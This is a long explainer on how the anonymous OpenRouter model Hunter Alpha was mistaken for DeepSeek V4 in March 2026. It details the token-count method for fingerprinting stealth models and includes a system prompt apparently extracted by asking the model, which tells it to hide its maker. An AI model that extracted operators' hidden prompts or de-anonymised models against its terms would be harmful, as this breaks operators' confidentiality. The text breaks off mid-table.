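# Why Hunter Alpha was taken for a secret DeepSeek V4 test in March 2026

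## Anonymous models on OpenRouter, and how one was identified in February 2026

On March 11, 2026, a free AI model called Hunter Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, a platform that gives programmers access to AI models from many companies. The listing didn't name the model's maker, and Reuters' *A mystery AI model has developers buzzing* (2026) reported speculation that the Chinese company DeepSeek was quietly testing V4, its awaited next model. The speculation was wrong. A week later, the phone maker Xiaomi said Hunter Alpha was an early build of its own MiMo-V2-Pro.

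Anonymous models had appeared on OpenRouter before Hunter Alpha, and people had tried to identify them. In February 2026, a programmer correctly traced one to its maker with a short script.

### OpenRouter and its stealth models

Companies that make large language models usually let other people's software use them over the internet for a fee, and each company has its own interface and accounts. OpenRouter, which started in early 2023, provides a single interface to all of them. A programmer sends a request that names a model, and OpenRouter forwards it to a company that runs that model and returns the answer. The programmer can try a different model by changing the name. Simon Willison's *30 posts tagged "openrouter"* shows that Willison, a programmer who asks new models to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, gets many of the drawings through OpenRouter.

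OpenRouter measures its traffic in tokens, the short pieces of text, often parts of words, that models read and write. Companies that sell access to models generally charge by the token. When OpenRouter announced its sale to the payments company Stripe in August 2026, it reported traffic of more than 10 trillion tokens a day, across more than 400 models and over 10 million developers and companies (OpenRouter, 2026, *OpenRouter is Joining Stripe*).

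A few of the models on OpenRouter are stealth models, which a company releases to the public under a code name without naming itself. The first was Quasar Alpha, released on April 3, 2025. OpenRouter's *"Stealth" model* (2025) introduced it as an early version of a long-context model from "one of the model labs". It was free to use, and OpenRouter asked for comments that it could pass on to the lab. Optimus Alpha followed. Eleven days after the first announcement, OpenRouter's *Quasar Alpha and Optimus Alpha Reveal* (2025) identified both as tests of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which was now on general sale. OpenRouter shut the free versions down at once.

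Chinese companies adopted the practice of releasing models anonymously. The Chinese-language article *Zhipu "Claims" the Mystery AI Model Ox Alpha* (Zhang Yaqi, 2026) says that ByteDance, Alibaba and Xiaomi released unsigned models in 2026. It also relays a list of models whose makers were later identified, including Owl Alpha, which was LongCat 2.0 from the delivery company Meituan. OpenRouter was still offering anonymous models in November 2026, when its *Stealth* page included a small one called Crouton Alpha.

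Under OpenRouter's *Stealth Program End User License Agreement* (2026), users get free access to a model in exchange for their data. The model's maker may receive their prompts and the model's answers, and may also keep these in full and train on them if the listing discloses this. OpenRouter can withhold the maker's name at the maker's request, and either can withdraw the model without notice. These terms date from September 2026, but the Quasar Alpha announcement had already warned that OpenRouter and the lab would log every prompt and answer. Data practices vary by model; Crouton Alpha's maker, for example, may retain prompts but does not train on them.

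An anonymous release gives a model's maker candid reactions as well as the logs, because developers who know who built a model already have an opinion of it. Zhipu AI, the Beijing company that makes the GLM models, said it released a model anonymously to get such feedback. *GLM-5* (GLM-5 Team, 2026) describes the feedback as "pure and unbiased" and states that the release got past "geopolitical biases", presumably meaning some Western developers' suspicion of Chinese models. Zhang adds that free access brings in real working traffic, and that this teaches a company more than its internal tests do.

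Claims that stealth models receive unbiased feedback deserve some skepticism. People use a free model partly because it is free, and the mystery attracts some who would not otherwise have tried it. A stealth model's usage ranking is therefore poor evidence of its quality, whether or not users' comments are reliable.

### What an outsider has to go on

A stealth model's maker supplies the technical figures in its listing, and outsiders can check few of them. The figures include the context window, which is the most text, in tokens, that the model can take into account at once. Some listings also give the number of parameters, the usual measure of a model's size. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model that are set by training.

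Many large models now have a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the model works on each token. Their makers quote both the total parameters and the active parameters, which are the ones used for each token. Willison gives the example of Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, which needs all 80 billion parameters in memory but uses only 3 billion at each step, so it answers much faster than its size would suggest. Anyone can verify such figures for a model with open weights, because its maker has published the parameters for download, usually along with the software that splits text into tokens. The public cannot check a stealth model's figures this way, because its parameters stay on private servers.

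To identify an anonymous model, people ask it who built it and what its knowledge cutoff is, meaning the date its training data ends (or the date the model gives for this). The answers are unreliable because whoever runs the service writes a system prompt, a set of hidden instructions placed before the user's message. These instructions can control how the model describes itself, including making it give a false name. Other people read the chain of thought, the reasoning text that many models write before the answer, and look for habits they have seen in another company's models. This takes judgment, and experienced people can disagree.

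The software around a model can also reveal who made it. OpenAI's error messages are laid out differently from Anthropic's, and the IDs on OpenAI's replies follow a distinctive pattern. According to Roo Code's *We Shipped a Stealth Model in 24 Hours Without Leaking the Provider* (2025), OpenRouter's staff disguised the error messages and changed the IDs in the roughly 24 hours before OpenAI's unreleased model went live.

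Much of the use of OpenRouter models is through agent frameworks, such as OpenClaw, which let a model plan and carry out tasks with other programs. To use another program, the model issues a "tool call", which has its own ID. Within days, Kilo, a company that makes coding tools, pointed out in *Quasar Alpha: What we know so far* that Quasar Alpha's tool-call IDs had OpenAI's format. Kilo also noticed that the model supported a "name" field in its messages, which only OpenAI and xAI offered at the time.

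Roo Code quotes a member of the OpenRouter team who had expected something like this and who said that differences in tokenization can also give a model away. These are harder to remove than error messages and IDs, which a gateway can quickly rewrite, because the way a model splits text into tokens goes back to its training.

### The token-count test

Every language model has a tokenizer, a fixed procedure and vocabulary for cutting text into tokens. The maker chooses it before training, and the model learns everything in terms of those tokens, so replacing a finished model's tokenizer requires a lot of new training. Makers choose different vocabularies, so the same sentence can be nine tokens with one company's tokenizer and twelve with another's.

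Outsiders cannot watch a stealth model's tokenizer at work, but they can see how many tokens it produces. OpenRouter returns with every answer the number of tokens in the request and in the reply, and, as it explains in OpenRouter's *Usage Accounting*, it takes these numbers from the model's native tokenizer. Customers depend on them. They check their bills against the counts, and agent software uses them to work out how full the context window is. The token-count test consists in comparing the reported counts with those that known tokenizers give for the same text. (OpenRouter's September 2026 terms forbid users to reverse engineer a stealth model. Whether that covers arithmetic on numbers which OpenRouter itself supplies is unclear.)

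The anonymous model Pony Alpha appeared on OpenRouter on February 6, 2026. It was free and had a context window of 200,000 tokens, and its listing recommended it for coding, agent work and roleplay. Kilo also offered the model in its own product. Kilo's *Announcing a Deep-Thinking New Stealth Model* described it as an evolution of a much-loved open-source model from "a global lab". One reader commented, "guess it is GLM 5".

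Dave Dean (2026) had the same suspicion and set out to check it in *Identifying Pony Alpha*. He explains the principle with the word "elephant", which one tokenizer might store as a single token and another might assemble from "ele", "p", "h" and "ant". When the prompt changes from "hello" to "hello elephant", the reported token count rises by one with the first tokenizer and by four with the second, so the increase shows which of the two the model uses.

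One prompt would not do, because the service adds text that the user never sees. There may be a system prompt, and there are the marks that separate the user's message from the model's reply. Call the number of these hidden tokens *H*, and let *t*(*x*) stand for the number of tokens in a text *x*. The reported count for the prompt *x* is then

count(*x*) = *H* + *t*(*x*)

and since *H* is unknown, this reveals nothing about *t*(*x*). Now add a string *s* to the end of the prompt and subtract:

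count(*x* + *s*) − count(*x*) = *t*(*s*)

Subtracting one token count from the other cancels out the hidden text. In Dean's illustration, "Hello" is counted as 2,014 tokens, nearly all of them hidden, and "Hello elephant" as 2,018, so the added word takes four. This works as long as the hidden text has the same length both times and no token spans the end of the old string and the start of the new one.

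A later case suggests that the hidden part can stay constant from one prompt to the next. In August 2026 the researcher Ben Davis tried 25 prompts on another stealth model, Ox Alpha, and every count was exactly 75 higher than for Zhipu's GLM-5.3, as Li Jia (2026) reported in the Chinese-language article *Mystery AI Model Outdoes GPT-5.6 and Claude in Coding Tests*.

The choice of strings matters more than their number. Ordinary English is nearly useless because common words are single tokens in most vocabularies. "Hello, world!" is four tokens in every tokenizer Dean tried. His 17 strings included Chinese and Russian phrases, lines of code, a web address and some emoji. Special tokens and long numbers were the most useful for telling tokenizers apart.

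Special tokens are markers that a developer reserves for steering the model, for instance to signal where a text ends or where somebody's turn begins. Each family of models has its own set. A marker counts as one token if it is in the tokenizer's vocabulary. Otherwise the tokenizer splits it into six or seven tokens, sometimes eleven. Such a gap rarely arises by accident, so a short count is strong evidence that the marker is in the vocabulary. A long count is weaker evidence that the marker is missing, because an operator can set a service to treat markers typed by users as plain text, which makes the count long even for the model's own markers.

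Long numbers help identify a model because tokenizers from different makers split digits differently. Dean used the fifteen digits 123456789012345. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 tokenizer turns them into 15 tokens, one per digit. The tokenizers of DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3 produce 5, which is consistent with groups of three. Pony Alpha used 9, which fits neither rule but matches the count from the tokenizer of Zhipu's older GLM-4.

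For the comparison Dean relied on Hugging Face, the site where makers of open-weights models publish them, and where their tokenizers are free to download. He ran four of these on his own machine, with the following results for the strings that tell most:

| String | Pony Alpha | GLM-4 | Qwen2.5 | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifteen-digit number | 9 | 9 | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| Pair of markers particular to GLM models | 2 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
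| End-of-text marker | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Turn-opening marker used by Qwen, with the word "system" | 7 | 7 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| DeepSeek's opening marker | 11 | 11 | 11 | 1 | 11 |
| Short Chinese phrase | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Three emoji (llama, horse, unicorn) | 7 | 9 | 3 | 8 | 9 |
| Matches with Pony Alpha over all 17 strings | | 16 | 11 | 10 | 10 |

The totals make the result look closer than it was. Six of the 17 strings have the same token count with Pony Alpha and all four tokenizers, so they don't help distinguish the candidates. On the other eleven, GLM-4 matches Pony Alpha ten times, Qwen2.5 five times, and DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 four times each.

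Only two strings, the long number and GLM's own pair of markers, match GLM-4 alone, but they are also the two least likely to match by chance. The evidence against DeepSeek is equally clear, since its opening marker is a single token in DeepSeek-V3 but took eleven on Pony Alpha. A service that reads markers as plain text would not explain these results, because Pony Alpha accepted GLM's markers and the long number doesn't involve markers.

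The remaining string, the emoji, took 7 tokens on Pony Alpha and 9 with the GLM-4 tokenizer. Dean reads this as a small update to the tokenizer, and so as a sign of a new model rather than a retrained GLM-4. Adding a few emoji to the vocabulary would indeed lower that count without changing the others. But Zhipu had released several models since GLM-4, up to GLM-4.7, and any of them could have introduced the change. Dean's table has only one GLM column, so it can't rule this out. The mismatch is therefore weak evidence that the model was new, though it hardly affects the identification of the family.

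### From a tokenizer to a maker

Dean claimed high confidence only that Pony Alpha's tokenizer was very similar to GLM-4's. He called it very likely that the model came from Zhipu. That inference relies on the fact that each developer tends to have its own tokenizer and keep it for a long time.

A company can introduce a new vocabulary with a new generation of models, and the test will then miss a model whose maker is on the list of candidates. A company that builds on another firm's open weights will normally keep their tokenizer, so the token counts will point to the wrong firm. A match on unusual strings is therefore good evidence of the model family but somewhat weaker evidence of the maker. A mismatch rules out the old tokenizer, but it counts against the maker only to the extent that the maker was likely to keep that tokenizer.

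The counts also cannot distinguish between models in the same family. Dean notes that a hypothetical GLM-4.8 would probably have had the same tokenizer as GLM-5. He settled on GLM-5 because it was reportedly due in February and people online were praising the quality of Pony Alpha's output. He had set OpenAI and Anthropic aside on similar grounds, because both had just released new models. His table has no column for Anthropic's Claude or xAI's Grok, so the test never compared them directly. This leaves a small gap in the evidence, given how specific the match is.

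Other evidence agreed with his. *GLM-5: China's First Public AI Company Ships a Frontier Model*, a 2026 post on Hugging Face, mentions that Pony Alpha identified itself as GLM in reply to certain prompts and that its style resembled the GLM series. These signs would be weak evidence on their own, because a system prompt can change the name a model gives and people judge style loosely. Their agreement with the token counts added some support because the counts did not depend on what the model had been told to answer.

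Zhipu released GLM-5 on February 11, according to Reuters' *Chinese AI startup Zhipu releases new flagship model GLM-5* (2026). Reuters later reported that Zhipu acknowledged Pony Alpha five days after the model appeared, which was also February 11. Zhipu also told the financial news service Yicai that Pony Alpha was GLM-5, according to Yicai Global's *Zhipu's Stock Pops After Chinese AI Startup Upgrades Flagship Model* (2026). The company published the weights of GLM-5, a mixture-of-experts model with 744 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active, so outsiders could inspect the model they had been using.

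The GLM-5 Team disclosed in its technical report that GLM-5 uses DeepSeek Sparse Attention, a method DeepSeek developed to process long texts with less computation by focusing on the tokens that matter. Chinese laboratories publish many of their methods and adopt one another's, so a model can use part of DeepSeek's design and come from another company.

The same report includes a preliminary tally of what users guessed while Pony Alpha was anonymous, but not how Zhipu collected it. About 45 percent of users guessed GLM-5, 25 percent Claude Sonnet 5, and 10 percent Grok. The other 20 percent guessed DeepSeek, which had not yet released V4.

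## What was expected of DeepSeek V4 before March 11, 2026

Some people who thought Pony Alpha was a DeepSeek model thought it was V4, according to the Hugging Face post *GLM-5*. Developers had been waiting for V4 for months, and by February they expected it any day.

### DeepSeek after V3 and R1

DeepSeek started in 2023 as a side project of a hedge fund, according to an AFP report in TechCentral.ie's *Waiting for DeepSeek* (2026). It released V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, in December 2024. DeepSeek used V3 to make R1, which came out in January 2025 and writes a chain of thought before it answers. In the researcher Nicholas Carlini's simple account, which Willison quotes, DeepSeek gave V3 many hard problems and trained it to do more of whatever led to right answers and less of whatever led to wrong ones.

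R1 performed about as well as the best American models, and DeepSeek seemed to have built it cheaply. The Next Web's *DeepSeek returns with V4-Pro and V4-Flash, a year after its 'Sputnik moment'* (2026) puts the claimed computing cost at under $6 million, which some analysts disputed. Techzine gives a figure of $294,000 for R1, which presumably covers just the extra training on top of V3, which already existed.

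On January 27, 2025, the Nasdaq fell 3 percent and the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in value, as Fortune (2025) reported. Investors had assumed that the best AI would need ever more of Nvidia's chips, and now they doubted it. DeepSeek's app also overtook ChatGPT as the top-rated free app in Apple's US App Store.

For the rest of 2025 DeepSeek only revised these two models. Willison's notes list a new V3 in March, a new R1 in May, V3.1 in August, the experimental V3.2-Exp around the end of September and V3.2 on December 1. None was much bigger than the original V3. V4 would therefore be DeepSeek's first new generation since the selloff, and its rivals prepared for it. The Express Tribune's *Chinese AI models festoon Spring Festival a year after DeepSeek shock* (2026), a Reuters report, describes Chinese companies rushing to release their own models in February to avoid being caught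 off guard by DeepSeek again.

### The launch dates

The Information, an American technology news site, was the first to report a date for V4, saying on January 9, 2026 that DeepSeek would release it in mid-February. The site had two sources with direct knowledge of the company's plans, according to DevOps.com's *DeepSeek to Unfurl AI Model With Enhanced Coding Capabilities in February*. Reuters repeated the story but could not immediately verify it, and DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters' request for comment (CGTN's *DeepSeek to launch coding-focused AI model, the Information reports* (2026) carries the Reuters text). A week later, DeepSeek was publishing technical papers but had still not commented on the timing, as The Star's *DeepSeek stays mum on next AI model release* (2026) noted.

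V4 was expected in mid-February, around Lunar New Year, which fell on February 17. By early February, however, a source had told the South China Morning Post that DeepSeek would release only a small update before the holiday, because its next major model was so large that training had fallen behind. The Decoder's *Chinese AI companies rush to ship new models before Lunar New Year* relayed the report. The investment bank Nomura still expected V4 in mid-February when it wrote to clients on February 10. The next day DeepSeek upgraded its chatbot, and the holiday then passed without V4, as the newspaper's source had predicted.

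The second launch date, early March, came from a February 28 Financial Times report that cited two people familiar with the matter, according to Hwang, a reporter for the Korean site Digital Today. TechNode's *DeepSeek plans V4 multimodal model release this week, sources say* (2026) repeated the story on March 2. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 tests China's AI ambitions against US rivals* linked the timing to the Two Sessions, China's annual parliamentary meetings, which began on March 4. V4 was not released that week either.

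On March 9, some users noticed a change on DeepSeek's website. TechBriefly's *DeepSeek V4 and Tencent Hunyuan AI model set for April launch* (2026) states that a lighter model called "V4 Lite" appeared there. *DeepSeek V4 Is the AI Industry's Biggest Tease* (2026), on the website Intelligibberish, is more cautious. It says the Chinese outlet Sina Tech reported an unannounced update with better coding and longer context, which users called V4 Lite. DeepSeek published nothing about it. The sighting shows at most that DeepSeek was changing its service, as it had in February.

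Intelligibberish counted five missed launch windows by March 15 but listed only three: Lunar New Year, early March and March 9. Only the first two are supported by a report from a named news organisation. DeepSeek had never announced a launch date, so it had not missed one.

Problems at DeepSeek had delayed the model. After the release, the Chinese outlet 36Kr reported that the company had suffered a serious training failure in mid-2025 and had also spent time moving its training software from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's (translated in ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4*, 2026). In March, outsiders knew only that the model was late. It could have been in final testing, which made a quiet trial on OpenRouter plausible, but it could equally have been far from ready.

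The press correctly reported an April release for V4 only after Hunter Alpha had appeared. The Chinese site DoNews' *DeepSeekV4* page, which collects its stories about the model, lists a March 14 headline giving April as the release month. TechBriefly and others credited the date to Whale Lab, a Chinese technology outlet.

Whale Lab's report also suggested that Hunter Alpha and a second anonymous model, Healer Alpha, could be early versions of V4. Whale Lab published the April launch date together with this guess, so the date was not independent support for it, although an April launch fitted well with a public trial in March. When Reuters reported Xiaomi's disclosure, in a story that The Standard carried, it still mentioned that Chinese outlets expected V4 as early as April.

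### What DeepSeek's chatbot already offered

The February upgrade matters more than the rumours because people could try it themselves. On February 11, some users of DeepSeek's app received a prompt to install version 1.7.4. Wallstreetcn's *Is the new model from DeepSeek here?* (2026) reported the same day that the context window had grown from 128,000 tokens to one million and that the model's knowledge cutoff was now May 2025. The previous cutoff was July 2024, according to the South China Morning Post, as summarised in TrendForce's *DeepSeek Expands Context Tenfold as Zhipu Rolls Out New Model* (2026). Reuters also reported the larger window on both the website and the mobile app.

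By March 11, DeepSeek's chatbot had been reporting a May 2025 knowledge cutoff for a month, and its context window had already grown to a million tokens. Anyone who noticed the same two features in an anonymous model could compare them with those of a working DeepSeek product.

Nobody outside the company knew for certain which model was behind the upgrade. Wallstreetcn called it a "gray test", a trial release to some users before the official release, and thought it might be the last one before V4. But the chatbot told Wallstreetcn's reporter that it was probably not V4 and more likely the final form of the V3 series. A chatbot's description of itself is weak evidence, but this one agrees with the South China Morning Post's source, who had predicted a small update to V3.

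CometAPI, a company that sells access to models, noted on its blog that the upgrade did not reach DeepSeek's own API, which stayed on V3.2 with the older cutoff. Developers could chat with the million-token model but not call it from a program, and a free listing on OpenRouter would have filled that gap. On the other hand, DeepSeek had just shown that it could test a new model on its own large user base without using another company's platform. It would have needed some further reason to hide its name, such as the candid reactions that Zhipu had wanted for Pony Alpha.

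### Where the specifications came from

By March the rumours had settled into a standard list of features, which came from separate sources, some much better than others. Intelligibberish lists about one trillion parameters, 32 to 37 billion of them active, a context window of one million tokens, and the ability to generate text, images and video. The article attributes these figures to "Financial Times reporting and private beta testers", as relayed in an analysis from a site called NxCode. Hwang's and TechNode's accounts of the Financial Times report include neither the parameter count nor the context window.

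**Coding.** The claim that V4 was strong at coding was the oldest and had a fairly good source. On January 9, The Information reported that V4 had beaten Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models at programming in internal tests. Its sources were unnamed, but the publication had spoken to them and stood behind the story. DeepSeek employees had run the tests themselves, and public accounts of the report gave no scores. Exact scores came later, from anonymous leaks. Gülen's *DeepSeek V4 and Tencent's new Hunyuan model to launch in April* (2026) gives a score of 83.7 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real bugs in open-source software, and attributes it only to "internal leaks". Even a correct score would have done little to identify an anonymous model, since every leading laboratory was working on coding.

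**One trillion parameters.** The figure goes back to the South China Morning Post's unnamed source, no later than early February. Before that people were guessing, and not all of them guessed so high. Introl's *DeepSeek V4 Targets Coding Dominance with Mid-February Launch* (2026), a post by an AI infrastructure company, expected "700B+", only slightly more than V3. Another post from the same company, *DeepSeek V4's 1-Trillion Parameter Architecture Targets Western AI Coding Dominance*, gave the trillion as a fact. The newspaper's source had also been right about the Lunar New Year update, which is some reason to trust the number. It was a round number, though, and the source had used it of DeepSeek's "next major model", which readers took to be V4. (The larger of the two V4 models that DeepSeek released in April has 1.6 trillion.)

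V4 was expected to have a context window of at least one million tokens. The Information had written of a breakthrough with "extremely long coding prompts" but gave no figure. Introl forecast "1M+" in its first post. Firm evidence came on February 11 from DeepSeek's chatbot, and after that it would have been surprising if V4 had offered less.

The million-token window was the best supported of the rumoured specifications, partly because DeepSeek had already published a technique that made it practical. In a standard language model, each token is compared with all the tokens before it, so going from 128,000 tokens to a million takes roughly sixty times as many comparisons. DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which the company introduced with V3.2-Exp, avoids most of this work. In its announcement, which Willison quotes, DeepSeek called V3.2-Exp an "intermediate step toward our next-generation architecture".

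The Financial Times's two sources said V4 would generate pictures and video as well as text. People shortened this to "multimodal", a word that also covers models that can take images as input but not generate them. The reports of the Financial Times story do not mention image input, and TrendForce noted in February that DeepSeek's upgraded chatbot still could not understand images. The expectation that V4 would take images as input seems to have come from the broad meaning of "multimodal". It was wrong, because the V4 released in April handles only text.

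Some developers looked for V4 in DeepSeek's public code instead. In January they found the name "MODEL1" in FlashMLA, a library that DeepSeek publishes on the code-sharing site GitHub, as Gülen reported in *DeepSeek reveals MODEL1 architecture in GitHub update ahead of V4* (2026). TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly prepares new flagship AI model ahead of Lunar New Year* (2026) explains why they thought it was a new design. The code listed MODEL1 next to "V32", the label for V3.2, and treated the two differently. For example, they had different layouts for the KV cache, which stores intermediate results so that a model doesn't have to process earlier text again for every new token. This was good evidence that DeepSeek was preparing software for another model. It was reasonable to infer that the model was V4, but the reports of the find don't give a size, context window or launch date.

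It was similarly easy to read too much into DeepSeek's papers. In January the company published mHC, a way of connecting the layers of a very deep network so that training stays stable, and Engram, which keeps fixed knowledge in a table in cheap memory where the model can look it up. Nomura expected V4 to use both. Kilo's *DeepSeek V4* went through the rumours one by one and marked Engram "TRUE" because DeepSeek had published the paper. But the paper proves only that DeepSeek had developed the technique, and companies publish plenty of research that they don't use in their next product. Neither technique could have helped an outsider recognise V4 on OpenRouter anyway, since both are internal to the model and a user sees only its text.

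### How unusual the rumoured pair was

People remembered two numbers, one trillion parameters and a context window of one million tokens. Other Chinese companies had already released trillion-parameter models. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5, a multimodal model, on January 26, and Ant Group released Ling-2.5-1T on the eve of Lunar New Year, according to ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Rings in the Year of the Horse*. The Shanghai company MiniMax had offered a million-token window in its M1 model since June 2025, though M1 had only 456 billion parameters.

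A model that matched both numbers would have stood out more than a model that matched only one. Still, the techniques for reaching each were public, and several Chinese laboratories had the money to combine them. Matching both was therefore good evidence of a serious developer, but fairly weak evidence that the developer was DeepSeek. People thought of DeepSeek first because they had been seeing both numbers linked to it for weeks.

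## March 11 to 17: what the listing said and what the model said about itself

The first sentence of OpenRouter's listing, *Hunter Alpha* (2026), gives the model one trillion parameters and a context window of one million tokens (exactly 1,048,576, or 2^20). The listing describes the model as "built for agentic use" in frameworks such as OpenClaw. It accepted text and images and returned text. It was free to use, but a notice warned users that the provider logged every prompt and answer and might use them to improve the model.

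A second anonymous model, Healer Alpha, appeared the same day on the same terms. OpenRouter's *Healer Alpha* (2026) describes it as a model that accepts visual and audio input as well as text. Its context window was 262,000 tokens, a quarter the length of Hunter Alpha's. Intelligibberish's *Hunter and Healer Alpha* correctly treated the two as a pair from one maker.

Intelligibberish also reported a rival theory that the pair came from Zhipu, based on the same anonymous account having earlier published Pony Alpha. But OpenRouter lists stealth models under its own name, whoever made them. Earlier ones on its page include models from Mistral, xAI, OpenAI and Nvidia, so the shared account was not evidence for any particular developer.

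### How much people used Hunter Alpha

Published figures for Hunter Alpha's first days differ by a factor of four. Reuters, citing OpenRouter's statistics, wrote that the model had processed more than 160 billion tokens as of Sunday, March 15. Song Xinyue's *China's AI Model Usage Surpasses America's for Two Straight Weeks* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily, also uses OpenRouter's data but gives 666 billion for the week ending that Sunday, which put Hunter Alpha seventh among all models.

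Reuters' figure most likely covers a single day. OpenRouter adds up prompt and answer tokens for each day, and its weekly ranking covers seven such days. Hunter Alpha was available for only the last five days of the newspaper's week, so it averaged about 133 billion tokens a day. If use was growing, about 160 billion would be expected for Sunday alone. The mistake was easy to make because the model's page showed usage per day. A copy of the OpenRouter listing from March 13 gives daily usage as 65 billion prompt tokens and 4 billion answer tokens.

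When Xiaomi came forward on March 18, the figure was over one trillion tokens. TechRepublic's *Xiaomi Unmasks Mystery AI Model Behind DeepSeek Buzz*, relaying Reuters, gives that total for Hunter Alpha alone, while Caixin Global (2026) gives it for Hunter Alpha and Healer Alpha together. Either is possible, since at 160 billion tokens a day Hunter Alpha would have passed a trillion by itself early on March 18.

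These numbers are less impressive than they look. The March 13 copy shows 16 prompt tokens for every answer token. Agent software typically resends the history of a task with each new step, so a single long job can use a very large number of prompt tokens. Reuters noted that much of Hunter Alpha's traffic came from such software and from programming tools. Hunter Alpha was also free, which increased its use. In the same week another free model, Step 3.5 Flash from the Chinese company StepFun, rose to second place, with 79 percent more use than the week before.

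### Early test results

Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who often tries out new models in public, tested Hunter Alpha on March 12 and found it "only okay", according to Intelligibberish. One of his two informal tests was the Lem Test, named after the science-fiction writer Stanisław Lem, who wrote a story in which a machine has to write a poem under absurd restrictions. In the other, the model draws a unicorn in TikZ, a language for describing diagrams in code, so it has to place the horn and legs without seeing the picture. AI CERTS's *Hunter Alpha Boosts Data Processing Capabilities* quotes Mollick's verdict as "average early performance", so one of the two wordings is presumably a paraphrase.

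Intelligibberish relayed other testers' complaints that the model did worse at mathematics and censored more than DeepSeek's earlier models. NDTV's *Mysterious 'Hunter Alpha' AI Goes Viral* quotes a Reddit user who put it level with Llama 3, a Meta model from 2024, and thought even DeepSeek-V3 was much better. AI CERTS reported that the model retrieved information well from long texts, but didn't identify the testers.

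This was weak evidence against Hunter Alpha being DeepSeek V4, which people expected to compete with the best American models. It was weak because an early build can be worse than the finished model, and poems and unicorns are a poor test of a model designed for agent work.

### The specifications and the price

Hunter Alpha's parameter count and context window matched those rumoured for V4. But the maker had supplied both numbers, and outsiders could check only the context window, by sending the model a very long text.

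Hunter Alpha also matched only some of the rumours about V4. According to the Financial Times's sources, V4 would generate pictures and video, but Hunter Alpha returned only text. Anyone who relied on the rumours to describe V4 should have counted this as a mismatch. Reuters' account of the overlap covers the two numbers but doesn't mention this difference.

Nabil Haouam, an engineer who builds agent systems, told Reuters that Hunter Alpha stood out for combining a long context window with reasoning and free access. He said most leading models with such a window are expensive to use heavily. But stealth models are normally free, and earlier ones had offered even longer windows. Sonoma Sky Alpha was free and had a window of two million tokens. Sherlock Think Alpha, which turned out to be xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, combined reasoning with a window of 1.8 million. The free access therefore pointed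 to a company that could pay for a lot of computing during a test. Reuters described DeepSeek as well funded, "like many of its Chinese competitors".

### "A Chinese AI model" with data to May 2025

Reuters also questioned Hunter Alpha and got the reply that it was "a Chinese AI model primarily trained in Chinese" and that its training data extended to May 2025. DeepSeek's own chatbot gave the same cutoff month. NDTV quoted a Reddit user who had also noticed the match and taken it as a sign of V4.

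A language model answers questions about itself the same way it answers any others, by continuing the text it is given, including the system prompt. If the system prompt contains "May 2025" and the user asks for the knowledge cutoff, "May 2025" is by far the most likely answer, whatever the training data contained.

Some companies publish their system prompts, so readers can see examples of this. Willison quotes one that Anthropic wrote for Claude Opus 5. It describes events of June and July 2026 and instructs the model to confirm them if a user asks. The events happened after the model's training data ended, so without the prompt it would have no information about them.

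Hunter Alpha's instructions may be public as well. On March 12, a GitHub user, DiyarD (2026), in *hunter alpha model system prompt*, posted what appears to be the complete text. It begins like a chatbot's reply ("Here are the complete system prompt instructions"), so DiyarD probably got it by asking the model. Most of it is advice on designing web pages, including a ban on purple gradients. The parts about identity are short:

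- The model's name is Hunter Alpha, it has one trillion parameters and a context window of one million tokens, and its creators are engineers "passionate about AGI" (artificial general intelligence).
- It has no other information about its creators, and must never name a real company as its maker.
- Its reliable knowledge cutoff is May 2025, and it should behave like a knowledgeable person from that month who is talking to someone in March 2026.
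- It is a Chinese AI model and must strictly comply with Chinese law.

Xiaomi has not confirmed the text, and a model can invent a system prompt when someone asks for one. The text also contains spelling mistakes that a company would probably have caught. But it closely matches the answers Reuters got, and independent logs show a hidden text of about this length.

The logs come from the testing site NC-Bench (2026), which sent Hunter Alpha a short puzzle on March 11. OpenRouter counted 46 tokens in the message, while the provider counted 2,093 in the full input. About three hours later, NC-Bench sent a different question, and the counts were 71 and 2,120. The surplus was therefore 2,047 tokens, then 2,049. The two counts may come from different tokenizers, so a small difference between the surpluses is normal. The provider also recorded about 2,000 tokens as cached each time, which means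 it had already processed the same text for an earlier request. This is what one would expect if the same instructions preceded every message. DiyarD's text has more than a thousand words and some code, which is roughly the right length for those instructions.

If the text is genuine, Hunter Alpha gave the cutoff and called itself Chinese because its maker had told it to. The legal instruction would also explain why testers found more censorship than in earlier DeepSeek models. Only the phrase "primarily trained in Chinese" has no counterpart in the instructions. The model may have picked that up in training or made it up.

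The answers could still have been true. A maker has a practical reason to supply the right cutoff, since the model can then warn users that its information is out of date. The answer "Chinese" was true, but it left every Chinese laboratory as a candidate.

### How much a matching cutoff could show

Suppose twelve Chinese companies were equally likely to have made Hunter Alpha, and V4 was certain to give May 2025 as its cutoff. Suppose also that the other eleven companies' cutoffs were spread evenly over the previous eighteen months, so that each had a 1 in 18 chance of matching. The match would then be a good clue, raising the probability that DeepSeek made the model from 1 in 12 to 18 in 29, or about 62 percent.

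But the calculation assumes the companies' dates are independent. If a quarter of the other companies' models would have given the same month, the match would raise the probability to only about 27 percent.

There is evidence that models from different companies give the same date, and often the wrong one. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked models 1,713 questions about hard-to-predict news events from 2021 to 2025, such as an actor's death. Another model graded the answers, and its grades agreed well with those of two human raters on a sample of 500 questions. The researchers then used a statistical procedure to find the dates at which a model's scores suddenly fell, which is where its knowledge runs out. Some models had two such drops, perhaps because they were trained in separate stages on different data.

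The researchers compared the measured dates with those the makers gave and those the models gave when asked. These five models, all from different companies, gave October 2023:

| Model | Company | Cutoff according to the company | Cutoff according to the model | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | OpenAI | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek | not stated | October 2023 | July 2024 |
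| Grok-3 | xAI | November 2024 | October 2023 | December 2024 |
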